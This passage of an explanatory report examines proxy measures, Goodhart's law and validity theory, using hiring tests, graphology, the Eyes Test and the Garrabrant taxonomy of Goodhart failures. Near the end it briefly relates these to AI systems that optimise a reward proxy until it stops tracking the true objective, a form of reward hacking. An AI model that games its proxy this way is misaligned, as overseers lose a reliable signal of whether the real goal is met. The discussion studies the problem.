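# Proxies that never tracked their goal: invalid measures and Goodhart's law

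## What a proxy is and two ways it can fail

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of a goal they cannot observe directly or in time. The goal is whatever the person choosing the measure wants more of. Schools use test scores as a proxy for what pupils know, and universities use publication counts as a proxy for true and relevant research. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, lists these examples among others and explains why a proxy rarely matches its goal. One reason is time, since nobody knows whether a finding will replicate when a journal has to decide whether to accept the paper. Another is limited resources, since a test can hold only so many questions and a paper can have only so many reviewers. Institutions accept the mismatch because they have to rank people and projects, and a ranking needs a single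 scale.

A proxy is worth using if it tracks the goal, meaning that cases high on the one tend to be high on the other. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two quantities lie on a rising straight line, and anyone who knows the proxy can read off the goal. At 0 no straight line through the data helps at all. Nobody can compute r without some observation of the goal, so checking a proxy takes a criterion: an independent and usually costly observation of the goal. In hiring, the proxy is an applicant's score, the goal is good work, and the criterion is most often a supervisor's rating. Personnel psychologists call the correlation between score and rating the predictive validity of the test. (In measurement theory "validity" is wider, and concerns what a score means as well as what it predicts.)

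Optimization pressure is any selection, training, intervention or incentive that pushes the proxy's value up. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes its simplest form with two functions, the goal G(s) and the proxy M(s), which each assign a number to every possible state of the world s. The decision-maker cannot act on G, so they admit only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. For example, an employer might interview only applicants above a cut-off score, and raising the cut-off increases the pressure. This kind of selection changes who gets through without changing the applicants, whereas training and incentives change the applicants, or at least their scores.

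### Goodhart's law

The best-known account of how proxies fail comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering a monetary aggregate, a measure of the total money in the economy. The Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had, up to then, the most stable relationship with nominal incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust might have loosened them anyway, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. By his own account,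 he meant this as a humorous throwaway line, and it rested on limited observation rather than any deeper theory.

The best-known version is shorter and came two decades later. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a commentary on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects one.

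Both wordings apply only where the proxy tracked its goal to begin with, since a regularity must exist before it can collapse and a measure must be good before it can cease to be good. In the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies stresses this about the British case, where the money supply had a reasonably stable relationship to activity and prices until policymakers tried to use it to control them. Davies objects that the aphorism replaces "statistical regularity" with "measure" and so turns a technical point about steering by indirect quantities into a general suspicion of targets. A measure can stay good as a target when it is the goal itself, or nearly so, because there is no proxy relation to break. Examples are room temperature for a thermostat and the number of smallpox infections for a campaign to eradicate smallpox.

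Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy that optimization causes, and they sort such collapses into four types. This report uses "Goodhart failure" in the same sense, to mean that a proxy that tracked the goal stops doing so because someone optimizes for it.

In looser use, people drop the condition and cite the law whenever a number is useless, without asking whether it was ever useful. Even Davies comes close to this. He calls "teaching to the test" a pure case of Goodhart's law, then says that its proper name would be "not testing for the outcomes you want". But a test that omits the wanted outcomes had that defect before any teacher taught to it. Its scores may still have tracked those outcomes while teachers ignored the test. Whether they did is a question of fact about the test's earlier record, and anyone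 who uses the aphorism assumes an answer to it.

### A contrast from hiring

An initially invalid proxy is one that did not track the goal before anyone optimized for it. Hiring has a good example, and a valid proxy to compare it with, because psychologists have spent most of a century correlating selection methods with later performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, pooled 85 years of this research into one table of 19 methods.

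The work-sample test has the highest validity in Schmidt and Hunter's table, at 0.54. It is a hands-on simulation of part of the job, such as repairing a series of defective electric motors. Graphology, the analysis of handwriting for signs of character, is near the bottom at 0.02. Only the applicant's age is lower, at −0.01, and Schmidt and Hunter included age partly to show the low end of the scale. They cite a 1979 report that 85 percent of French firms routinely used graphology in hiring, and they mention no earlier period in which it predicted performance better.

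In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) correct the figure for work samples to 0.33. They mainly criticize a statistical adjustment in the older literature. People who already hold a job may vary less in their test scores than applicants do, which lowers the observed correlation, and earlier reviewers overcorrected for this. The work-sample figure, however, fell for another reason. The older estimate drew on a narrative review from 1974, which Sackett and colleagues replaced with a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies. The average observed correlation in those studies was 0.26, and correcting for noise in the performance measures raises it to 0.33. The drop of 0.21 is the largest in the revision, but work samples remain among the four strongest predictors.

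Sackett and colleagues did not have the information to re-estimate the 0.02 for graphology. They listed it for completeness and left it out of their comparison, so the figure still rests on research from the 1980s. The gap between the two methods is smaller than it looked in 1998 but still wide.

Schmidt and Hunter give a formula that turns the gap into money. Compared with hiring at random, the yearly gain in output per new employee is

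r × SD × Z

where SD is the standard deviation of workers' output in dollars and Z is the average test score of the new hires, in standard deviations above the average applicant. For a job that pays $40,000 they put SD at $16,000 or more. An employer who takes the top half of applicants gets a Z of about 0.8 if scores follow a bell curve. A work-sample test at 0.33 then adds roughly $4,200 a year per hire, and handwriting analysis at 0.02 adds roughly $260.

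Now suppose that the repair test, which always uses the same eight motors, becomes well known, and a training firm drills applicants on those eight faults until they can fix them by rote. Scores rise, but an applicant who could not diagnose a ninth fault now scores as well as an experienced mechanic, so the correlation with later performance drops. This is a Goodhart failure. The coaching is hypothetical, and the two reviews give the starting validity but don't measure any decline. Of the 54 studies behind the 0.33, 53 tested people who already had the job and presumably had little reason to cram, so the figure is probably close to the validity of a work sample when nobody is training to raise their score.

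Pressure spoils some measures in this field but not others. Schmidt and Hunter describe how the job tryout, in which a firm hires almost anyone and dismisses weak performers after six to eight months, decays in use. In their experience, supervisors dislike dismissing people and gradually lower the standard until passing means little. The studies they cite do not support the concern that co-workers' ratings of one another are just as vulnerable, even though friends could agree to trade high marks. Goodhart wrote only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse under pressure, so whether a given proxy fails has to be checked case by case.

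An employer's response to a disappointing test should depend on which of the two failures occurred. If coaching has spoiled a work sample, easing the pressure can make it informative again. The firm can rotate the motors, keep the faults secret, or give the test less weight so that cramming is no longer worth the effort. Applicants still differ in the skill that made the test informative, so their scores can reflect it again. Recovery may be partial, because people who have memorized eight faults do not forget them when the stakes fall.

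None of this helps with handwriting. A firm could stop announcing that it uses graphology, or cut its weight in the decision from half to a tenth, and the correlation would not change. In the formula above, easing the pressure alters Z, but with r near zero the product is near zero for any Z. Cutting the weight does limit the damage, but only because the decision then depends more on other measures. A manager who has learned only Goodhart's law might even spend money trying to catch applicants who practice their penmanship, without making better hires.

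A different proxy can help, and sometimes the data for one has already been collected. Vocational interests had a validity of 0.10 in the 1998 table. Sackett and colleagues raised this to 0.24 by using a newer meta-analysis and scoring how well a person's interests matched the job instead of the level of any single interest. The questionnaires still asked people what they liked doing, and the improvement came from changing the score.

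### Two senses of "never tracked"

The claim that a proxy never tracked its goal can mean two things, and graphology research contains a clear example of each.

In some studies, where applicants all had to copy the same passage from a book, there was no evidence that anyone, graphologist or not, could extract valid information about personality or job performance from the handwriting. Here "never tracked" means that the proxy and the goal were uncorrelated.

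In other studies the applicants wrote on any subject they liked. The graphologists' judgments then correlated weakly with the outcomes, at about 0.18 to 0.20, and untrained readers did equally well. Schmidt and Hunter conclude that the information came entirely from the content of the scripts, such as verbal fluency and grammar, and not from the handwriting. In this second sense, the proxy correlated with the goal but did not depend on it.

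A proxy depends on the goal if a change in the goal would, by itself, change the proxy. Here the goal is an applicant's skill at the job on the day of the test. A mechanic who was better at repairs would fix more motors, so the work-sample score depends on the goal. The graphologist's rating of a welder's essay does not, because better welding skill wouldn't change the essay. Learning to write fluently would raise the rating without improving his welds. The essay score still predicts skill slightly, presumably because a third factor, perhaps schooling or general ability, affects both the writing and the work.

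Manheim and Garrabrant have a small model of this situation, which they call an ignored shared cause. A hidden quantity X sets the average of both goal and proxy, and each then gets its own independent noise:

proxy ~ normal(X, σₘ²)

goal ~ normal(X, σ_g²)

If X varies across the population with variance v, the correlation r between proxy and goal is v divided by the square root of (v + σₘ²)(v + σ_g²). With v = 1 and both noise variances equal to 4, r is 1/5, about the size of the free-essay result. Among people with the same value of X, proxy and goal vary only through unrelated noise, so r is zero. The proxy is informative about the goal only insofar as it is informative about X. The correlation was also zero in the copying exercise, but there the applicants still differed in ability, and copying kept those differences from affecting what they wrote.

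An employer who compares scores with later performance will catch an uncorrelated proxy, given a large enough sample. The essay score passes this check at first because its correlation with performance is 0.2. Then applicants learn that the readers reward fluent prose and pay somebody to polish theirs, and the correlation disappears. This fits the definition of a Goodhart failure, since optimization destroyed an existing correlation, although unlike in the coached repair test, skill at the job never affected the score. Easing the pressure on applicants to score well might restore the correlation, but a welder who improved at welding would still get the same essay score.

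## What it means for a measure to be valid

A graphologist's rating of a welder's essay may correlate at about 0.2 with the quality of his later work, even though welding better would not raise the rating. Whether the rating is valid depends on whether the employer claims that it predicts performance or that it measures welding skill. It may predict performance slightly better than guessing, but it looks useless as a measure of skill. Measurement theorists have disagreed since the 1950s about how these two kinds of claim relate, including whether the right pattern of correlations could ever be enough to establish that a rating measures a skill.

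### Criterion, content and construct validity

The vocabulary for validity comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what research a test needs before publication. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the categories in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Criterion validity is a test's correlation with a criterion. In the predictive form, familiar from hiring, the criterion comes later. In the concurrent form, it comes at about the same time, as when a school checks a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation. What people do during the test doesn't matter in itself. An employer may not care whether anyone can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about.

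A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of a wider set of tasks that matter to the tester. The tester defines that set and samples from it systematically, so the test is justified by how well it covers the set, and its scores don't need to correlate with another measure. Before any applicant takes the repair test, an experienced mechanic could judge whether its eight motors are a good sample of the faults a mechanic meets.

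Construct validity concerns attributes that no single observation can establish, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. The question arises whenever there is no accepted criterion or set of tasks that fully defines the attribute. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that scores highly on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The score is reasonable evidence that the system can solve textbook linear algebra, an ability anyone can check directly, but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which is a construct.

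Relying on criteria instead of constructs isn't necessarily safer, because a criterion is often no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who uses a count of dots in a patient's copy of a figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks it against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient shows no such sign, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The dot count may be as good a sample of rigid behavior as the straightened blotter. The same problem arises in hiring. If supervisors favor employees who express themselves well, essay scores will predict supervisors' ratings better than they predict the quality of employees' welds.

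### The network around a construct

When there is no trustworthy criterion, Cronbach and Meehl look to theory for support. They call the interlocking laws that involve a construct its nomological network. Some of these laws connect the construct to other constructs, and at least some must involve things people can observe. A researcher who claims that a test measures the construct can use these laws to predict how the scores should behave, then collect data to test the predictions.

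"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. The two interpretations make different predictions about, for instance, how much the students would sweat if their money were threatened.

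Later findings show that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score higher on average than patients with depression, who score higher than people without a diagnosis. Correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible, which makes it hard to argue that X measures ambition. No single figure is decisive, but together they support X as a measure of anxiety, because a theory of anxiety can accommodate all the positive correlations and did not predict any where none appeared.

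Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variance, or spread in scores, that they have in common. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variance in the test is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity, which would put that share between 36 and 84 percent.

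On this approach, a measure of welding skill should give experienced welders higher scores than beginners of similar schooling, and scores should rise after a welding course. A rating of the welder's essay would probably fail both tests. It fits much better into a network around verbal ability, which would also explain why it weakly predicts many different outcomes. The 0.2 alone doesn't show whether the essay measures welding skill or verbal ability.

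The effects of coaching are also evidence of whether a test is valid. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's distinction that a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. On this view, the repair test that applicants can pass by rote was a flawed measure even before anyone coached them.

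Cronbach and Meehl admit that a failed prediction has at least three explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. A developer who likes the test can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl therefore demand new data for any revised theory, and they put the burden of proof on the test's defenders when someone wants to use it in practice. Psychologists have often not taken on this burden. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack notes that few researchers follow the advice to quantify construct validity with a network, and he concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

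### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959) made part of this program much more concrete in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Their starting point was that every test combines a trait with a method. A questionnaire score reflects both what the questions are about and how people tend to answer questionnaires. Ratings are subject to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for everything. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he considered far too high to be true.

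A good measure needs both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is the absence of high correlations with measures of other traits. To collect both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates every correlation. Campbell and Fiske include a small example with data from 1956 on 166 people, whose intelligence and effort were measured by both peer ratings and objective tests.

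| | Peer rating, intelligence | Peer rating, effort | Objective, intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer rating, effort** | 0.66 | | |
| **Objective, intelligence** | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| **Objective, effort** | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The convergent evidence is the two correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. Both are well above zero, so a researcher who published only these would seem to have two decent measures.

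These correlations should also be higher than any between measures that share neither trait nor method, but they are not. The objective measure of effort correlates at 0.46 with peers' ratings of intelligence, which is higher than its correlation with peers' ratings of effort. Peers' ratings of intelligence are as closely related to the objective measure of effort as to the objective measure of intelligence.

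A stricter test requires correlations between different measures of the same trait to exceed those between different traits measured by the same method. The peer ratings fail again, since ratings of intelligence and effort correlate at 0.66, while the objective measures of the two traits correlate at only 0.10. Much of the apparent link between intelligence and effort seems to be a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske also require the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used, but checking this takes at least three traits.

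They called the picture ambiguous, and most of the other data sets they examined were worse. Typically the method accounted for more of the variance than the trait did. They suspected that published validity figures looked better mainly because researchers reported single convergent correlations without the rest of the table. Statisticians have since built elaborate models to separate trait from method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to update the framework, reports that these models often fail to converge and that there is no consensus on how to specify them.

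An employer could apply the same check to the essays by adding a second trait, such as clerical skill. If the rating predicts clerical work as well as it predicts welding, or better, then whatever it measures is not specific to welding. Discriminant evidence like this can reveal a shared cause that a single correlation with performance would not.

### Reliability, and what noise does to a correlation

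Reliability is easy to confuse with validity because both involve agreement between measurements. Campbell and Fiske place them on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Two graphologists might agree exactly on the slant and spacing of every applicant's handwriting. Their scores would be highly reliable even if they were unrelated to how well the applicants would do the job.

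Low reliability, on the other hand, can make a sound proxy look useless. Classical test theory treats each score as a true part plus random error, and defines reliability as the true part's share of the total variance. Random errors on two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true parts, so they add nothing to the covariance between the scores. They do enlarge the spread of each score. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the noise shrinks it:

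observed r = true r × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of criterion)

If the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for the proxy but only 0.5 for the criterion, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32. Someone who didn't know the criterion was noisy might reject a reasonably good proxy. The same logic underlies the correction of the work-sample figure from 0.26 to 0.33, which implies a reliability of about 0.6 for the measures of job performance.

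Noise cannot explain every low correlation. With the same two reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.02 corrects only to 0.03. A 1934 study of schoolchildren, which Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, falls between these cases. Classmates rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same traits. The two methods correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 for the same trait. The association test had reliabilities of only 0.28 to 0.42, against 0.74 to 0.89 for the ratings. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlations to between about 0.18 and 0.28, so even without noise the two methods would mostly have measured different things. The ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, so they were apparently reliable measures of how highly classmates thought of a child in general.

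The formula also assumes that errors on the two measures are independent. When one person supplies both ratings, the errors are likely to be correlated, which can raise the observed correlation above the true one. An inflated correlation is more dangerous to an employer than an understated one, because people rarely look for errors in a result they like.

### Validity as a property of interpretations

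By the 1990s the dominant view had combined the separate types of validity into one. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service gave its best-known statement. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Coverage of content and correlations with criteria both count as evidence for construct validity. A test itself is neither valid nor invalid. Cronbach and Meehl had already made this point when they wrote that one validates only "a principle for making inferences". Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of validity, which remains the most disputed part of his view.

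Messick names two main threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the measure is too broad, so scores also depend on something other than the construct. This can lower or raise scores. Poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge deserves on a science test full of difficult prose, while pupils who spot a clue in the format of the questions, or who already know a reading passage, get higher marks than they deserve.

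Both threats can affect the same test. A test with eight motors may leave out most of the faults a mechanic has to diagnose, and applicants who have seen those eight before will do better for a reason unrelated to diagnostic skill. The essay rating is an extreme case, since it leaves out welding altogether and depends only on things irrelevant to welding.

Whether variance is irrelevant depends on how the scores are interpreted, and Messick allows an exception for pure prediction. If the only aim is to predict a criterion, and performance on that criterion takes reading skill as well as knowledge, then differences in reading skill are relevant. Similarly, writing fluency would count for a welder who has to write inspection reports. The exception does not obviously cover a welder who never writes at work, since his essay predicts his performance only through a shared cause.

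The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned the focus on interpretations into a procedure. Anyone who proposes to use a score first writes out the claims that lead from the score to the decision, then checks them one at a time, giving most attention to the doubtful ones. For example, a school that wants to use a mathematics test to decide who is ready for an advanced course assumes that the course requires certain skills and that the test covers them. It also assumes that pupils would score about the same on a different set of questions, that writing ability doesn't affect the marks much, and that pupils with high marks will do better in the course. Strong evidence for the last claim doesn't make up for a lack of evidence for another claim on which the decision depends.

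The essay's validity therefore depends on how the employer uses it. To shortlist applicants, the employer needs to assume little more than that higher ratings go with better work, among people like these applicants and under the same conditions. There is a little evidence for that. To decide which employees need more welding training, the employer also has to assume that a low rating indicates poor welding, and the argument fails at that step.

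### Validity as causation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because heat expands the mercury. Under this definition, correlations between its readings and other quantities are at most evidence of validity, not part of what validity means.

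The essay rating is then invalid as a measure of welding skill, and would remain so even if its correlation with performance were 0.9. Conversely, a repair test would still be valid if every applicant were equally good at repairs. Its scores would correlate with nothing of interest, but the test would still respond to skill.

For Messick, validity is a degree of support that changes as evidence comes in. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, instead equates the validity of a test with the truth of the statement that its scores measure the attribute. Because a statement can be false while all the available evidence favors it, on this view a proxy can be invalid for decades without anyone having reason to suspect it. Discovering that it is invalid changes only what people know about it.

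The causal account also leads Borsboom and colleagues to want validation studies to examine how an attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. The older writers differ from them more about the definition of validity than about which evidence is worth collecting. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test, because finding that most mistakes come from misreading the questions would change how we interpret a supposed measure of mathematical competence. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind the answers might provide the most illuminating evidence.

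The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom notes that theorists asked to define intelligence each gave a slightly different answer. He also doubts that psychology has theories precise enough to fix the meaning of its terms, and calls the supposed nomological networks "nomological sketchwork". *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* also recommends moving away from nomological networks, and separating the evaluation of theories from the validation of tests. If the theories are this loose, it is also hard to establish that an attribute such as intelligence exists as a single cause of anything. Cronbach and Meehl did not need to establish this, because in their view researchers adopt a construct for as long as it works and never prove it correct.

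Another weakness of the definition is that many bad measures partly satisfy it. Knowledge of science causes some of the variation in scores on the science test with difficult prose, but so does reading ability. Peers' ratings of effort probably reflect both effort and general impressions. Because the definition is yes-or-no, it does not specify how much of the variation the right cause must produce. Messick's two threats, or the bounds in the creativity example, are more useful for that.

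The causal condition matters most in choosing a proxy to measure change. The essays may help an employer rank applicants, but they cannot show whether a welding course worked.

### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The accounts differ in principle, but a widely used measure can fall short on nearly all of them. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, whose current version dates from 2001, people look at 36 photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person in each is thinking or feeling. Researchers in many countries use the test to measure social cognitive ability. They nearly always add up the correct answers into a single score, and they often compare scores across populations.

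A single total makes sense if the 36 items largely reflect one ability. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that they often don't. Factor analysis can test whether one underlying dimension accounts for the correlations among the answers, and studies of several language versions found that a single dimension fits poorly. A study in South Africa found that the structure of the answers could differ between ethnic and linguistic groups in the same country. In a 2022 meta-analysis, half of the estimates of internal consistency, the extent to which the items agree with one another, fell below the conventional minimum.

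The test may still be useful despite these results, since some of its items may well respond to social understanding. But the totals are hard to interpret. Two groups with the same average may have reached it through different abilities, and a difference between groups might come from something like vocabulary, since the answers are words. By the attenuation formula, low consistency also makes correlations with other measures look weaker than they are. Half of the samples may have this problem, and a researcher can't tell from earlier studies whether a new sample has it too.

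Higgins and colleagues try to explain why journals keep publishing studies with so little evidence of validity. They build on work by John and colleagues, who argue that a proxy has to be legible, meaning simple enough for people to observe and reward. Professional standards call for many kinds of validity evidence, some far more legible than others. A reliability coefficient fits into one line of a methods section, whereas an account of what social cognition is and how it would produce the answers takes pages and is open to dispute. So researchers report the coefficient and leave out the account. Higgins and colleagues call this "proxy pruning" and warn that it lets through scores that fuller evidence would have shown to be invalid.

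They find the same habit in research on well-being, where almost every measure correlates with almost every other. Some researchers judge a well-being questionnaire better if it correlates more strongly with income, governance and freedom. That might be right if well-being means quality of life, but it is much less clear if well-being means happiness. Until researchers decide which they mean, the stronger correlation is not evidence that the questionnaire is better.

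Higgins and colleagues present pruning as a case of proxies becoming targets. This is plausible for the evidence of validity, because a researcher who needs a high consistency coefficient can write items that nearly repeat one another. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that high internal consistency may lower validity. It is less clear that the Eyes Test itself became a target. People who take it in a study have little reason to raise their scores, and Higgins and colleagues cite no period in which a single dimension fitted the answers well before it stopped fitting. Their evidence is equally compatible with a total score that never measured a single ability.

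## What the four-way Goodhart classification assumes at the start

A common way to diagnose a failed proxy, especially in writing about AI, is to classify it as one of four types of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. Garrabrant (2017) introduced the types in a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and within a few months Manheim and Garrabrant added subtypes and simple mathematical models. Each type requires that the proxy and goal were somehow related before anyone applied pressure. If the Eyes Test total never measured a single ability, it may not fit any of the four.

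### Regressional and extremal failures

In the regressional type, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

proxy = goal + noise, with noise ~ normal(μ, σ²)

Cases with very high proxy values tend to have high goal values, but they also tend to have noise that raised the proxy. Picking the top scorers therefore means picking partly for luck, and the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. Garrabrant uses height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps directly, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was, in his view, only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.

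Suppose the goal and the noise both average zero, with variances v and σ². The best estimate of the goal for a case with proxy value m is then m × v / (v + σ²). If the variances are equal, an applicant who scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. This shortfall grows with the score, but applicants with higher scores are still better on average.

This works because the goal is part of the proxy. Their correlation is the square root of v / (v + σ²), which is close to zero only if the variance of the noise, σ², is much larger than the variance of the goal, v. The correlation of 0.02 that Schmidt and Hunter reported for graphology would require σ² to be about 2,500 times v.

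In the extremal type, selection moves cases into a region where the relationship people had observed no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″, but a pituitary disorder caused his height and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. Someone may have fitted too simple a formula to a limited range, such as a straight line to a slight curve, and the error grows outside that range. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary a:

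goal = proxy + x, if proxy ≤ a

goal = proxy + y, if proxy > a

With x = 0, y = −10 and a = 50, raising the proxy from 50 to 51 lowers the goal from 50 to 41. The paper's example of such a boundary is the design limit of a wind gauge. Above that limit, the gauge reads too low and its relation to wind damage changes.

Garrabrant also describes a case in which no formula changes. Someone draws points from a bell-shaped cloud in which proxy and goal are correlated, excludes any point beyond a fixed distance from the center, and picks the point with the highest proxy value. If there are only a handful of points, the chosen one usually has a good goal value too. With an enormous number of points, it lies at the edge of the permitted circle, where the goal is back at its average, because the distance limit then matters more than the correlation. In all of these cases, the proxy must have tracked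 the goal at least roughly over the ordinary range.

### Causal and adversarial failures

Causal failures arise when someone acts on a proxy instead of selecting by it. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Playing won't make the person taller, though picking skilled players would still be a good way to find tall people. His test for this type of failure is whether the problem disappears when one selects cases with high proxy values instead of producing them.

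Manheim and Garrabrant describe three interventions of this kind. A teacher can set the proxy directly by changing the grades. A regulator can also act on an intermediate link between goal and proxy, or on a cause that the two share. Their example of a shared cause is general test-taking skill, which affects scores on two correlated tests. If a teacher trains that skill, the two scores will probably correlate less than before.

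Suppose each score is the sum of knowledge, test-taking skill and noise specific to that test, all with equal variance. The two tests then correlate at 0.67. If coaching brings every pupil to the same level of test-taking skill, the correlation falls to 0.50. If one test is the proxy and the other is the goal, the fall counts as a Goodhart effect. But if the goal is knowledge, the coaching has improved the proxy by removing what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, and a score's correlation with knowledge rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

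The causal type requires the least of the proxy beforehand. The proxy must correlate with the goal, but the correlation can come entirely from a shared cause, as with the job applicants' essays that weakly predicted performance. The type therefore covers some proxies that never depended on the goal, but only if they once correlated with it.

The adversarial type involves a second party with different aims. A team that recruits on reported height gives aspiring players a reason to lie about it. Adversaries make high proxy values coincide with what they want, "thus destroying the correlation with your goal", as Garrabrant puts it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the effect of a reward by adding the proxy to the agent's own goal. The agent then looks for a cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked. In the possibly apocryphal story they cite, the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras,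 and people bred cobras to collect the money. This type also assumes that the proxy was related to the goal at the start. Reported heights were mostly honest before the team relied on them, and dead cobras mostly came from the wild before the British paid for them.

### A proxy that starts at zero

One model in the 2018 paper does contain an uncorrelated proxy. It represents Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

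regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X

agent's proxy = agent's goal × X

where X raises the regulator's proxy without serving the regulator's goal. They note that the agent's proxy has zero correlation with the agent's goal over all possible states, but a positive one among the states that the regulator selects. Strictly, the zero requires X to average zero, although they allow it any average.

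When X is negative as often as positive, multiplying the agent's goal by X reverses the goal's sign half the time. The regulator keeps states where its own proxy is high, and X is positive in most of these, so reversals become rare. If the two goals and X are independent and follow standard normal distributions, and the regulator keeps the top tenth of states, the correlation between the agent's proxy and its goal rises from 0 to about 0.85.

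Pressure from one party can therefore make another party's useless proxy informative. But in this model the Goodhart effect occurs in the regulator's proxy, and the equation includes the regulator's goal in that proxy from the start.

### The assumption in the texts

The assumption is explicit in both sources. Garrabrant defines the proxy as one that was "observed to correlate" with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a "collapse of the statistical relationship", and they introduce the subject with a metric that "can be used to improve a system" until someone pushes it too far. Even in their model of an ignored shared cause, they call the metric "valid as a proxy for the goal".

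Later writers also read the law this way. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns AI systems that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Its informal statement of the law is that optimizing the proxy should at first improve the true objective, and do harm only after the correlation breaks down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the four types as reasons why "a useful measure can become unreliable under optimization". It adds that a positive correlation over some reference set of cases is limited evidence, because it does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal.

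Only the regressional type is sometimes described more loosely. Garrabrant writes that it appears whenever proxy and goal "are not exactly the same". *Embedded Agency* (2019), which restates the classification, says it occurs when there is "a less than perfect correlation" between them. A correlation of zero is also less than perfect, so on a literal reading graphology is a case of regressional Goodhart.

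That reading leads to bad advice. Garrabrant recommends that someone facing only this type still choose the option with the highest proxy value, since it will be better in expectation than the alternatives. That works for choosing basketball players by height but not for choosing job applicants by handwriting. *Embedded Agency* suggests "just use Bayes", which here means adjusting each score toward the average, with a larger adjustment for a noisier proxy. If the proxy carries no information, every applicant gets the same estimate, and the employer can see that the scores are useless. But to make this adjustment, the employer has to know how noisy the scores are, and needs a criterion to find that out.

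### Whether the regressional type belongs

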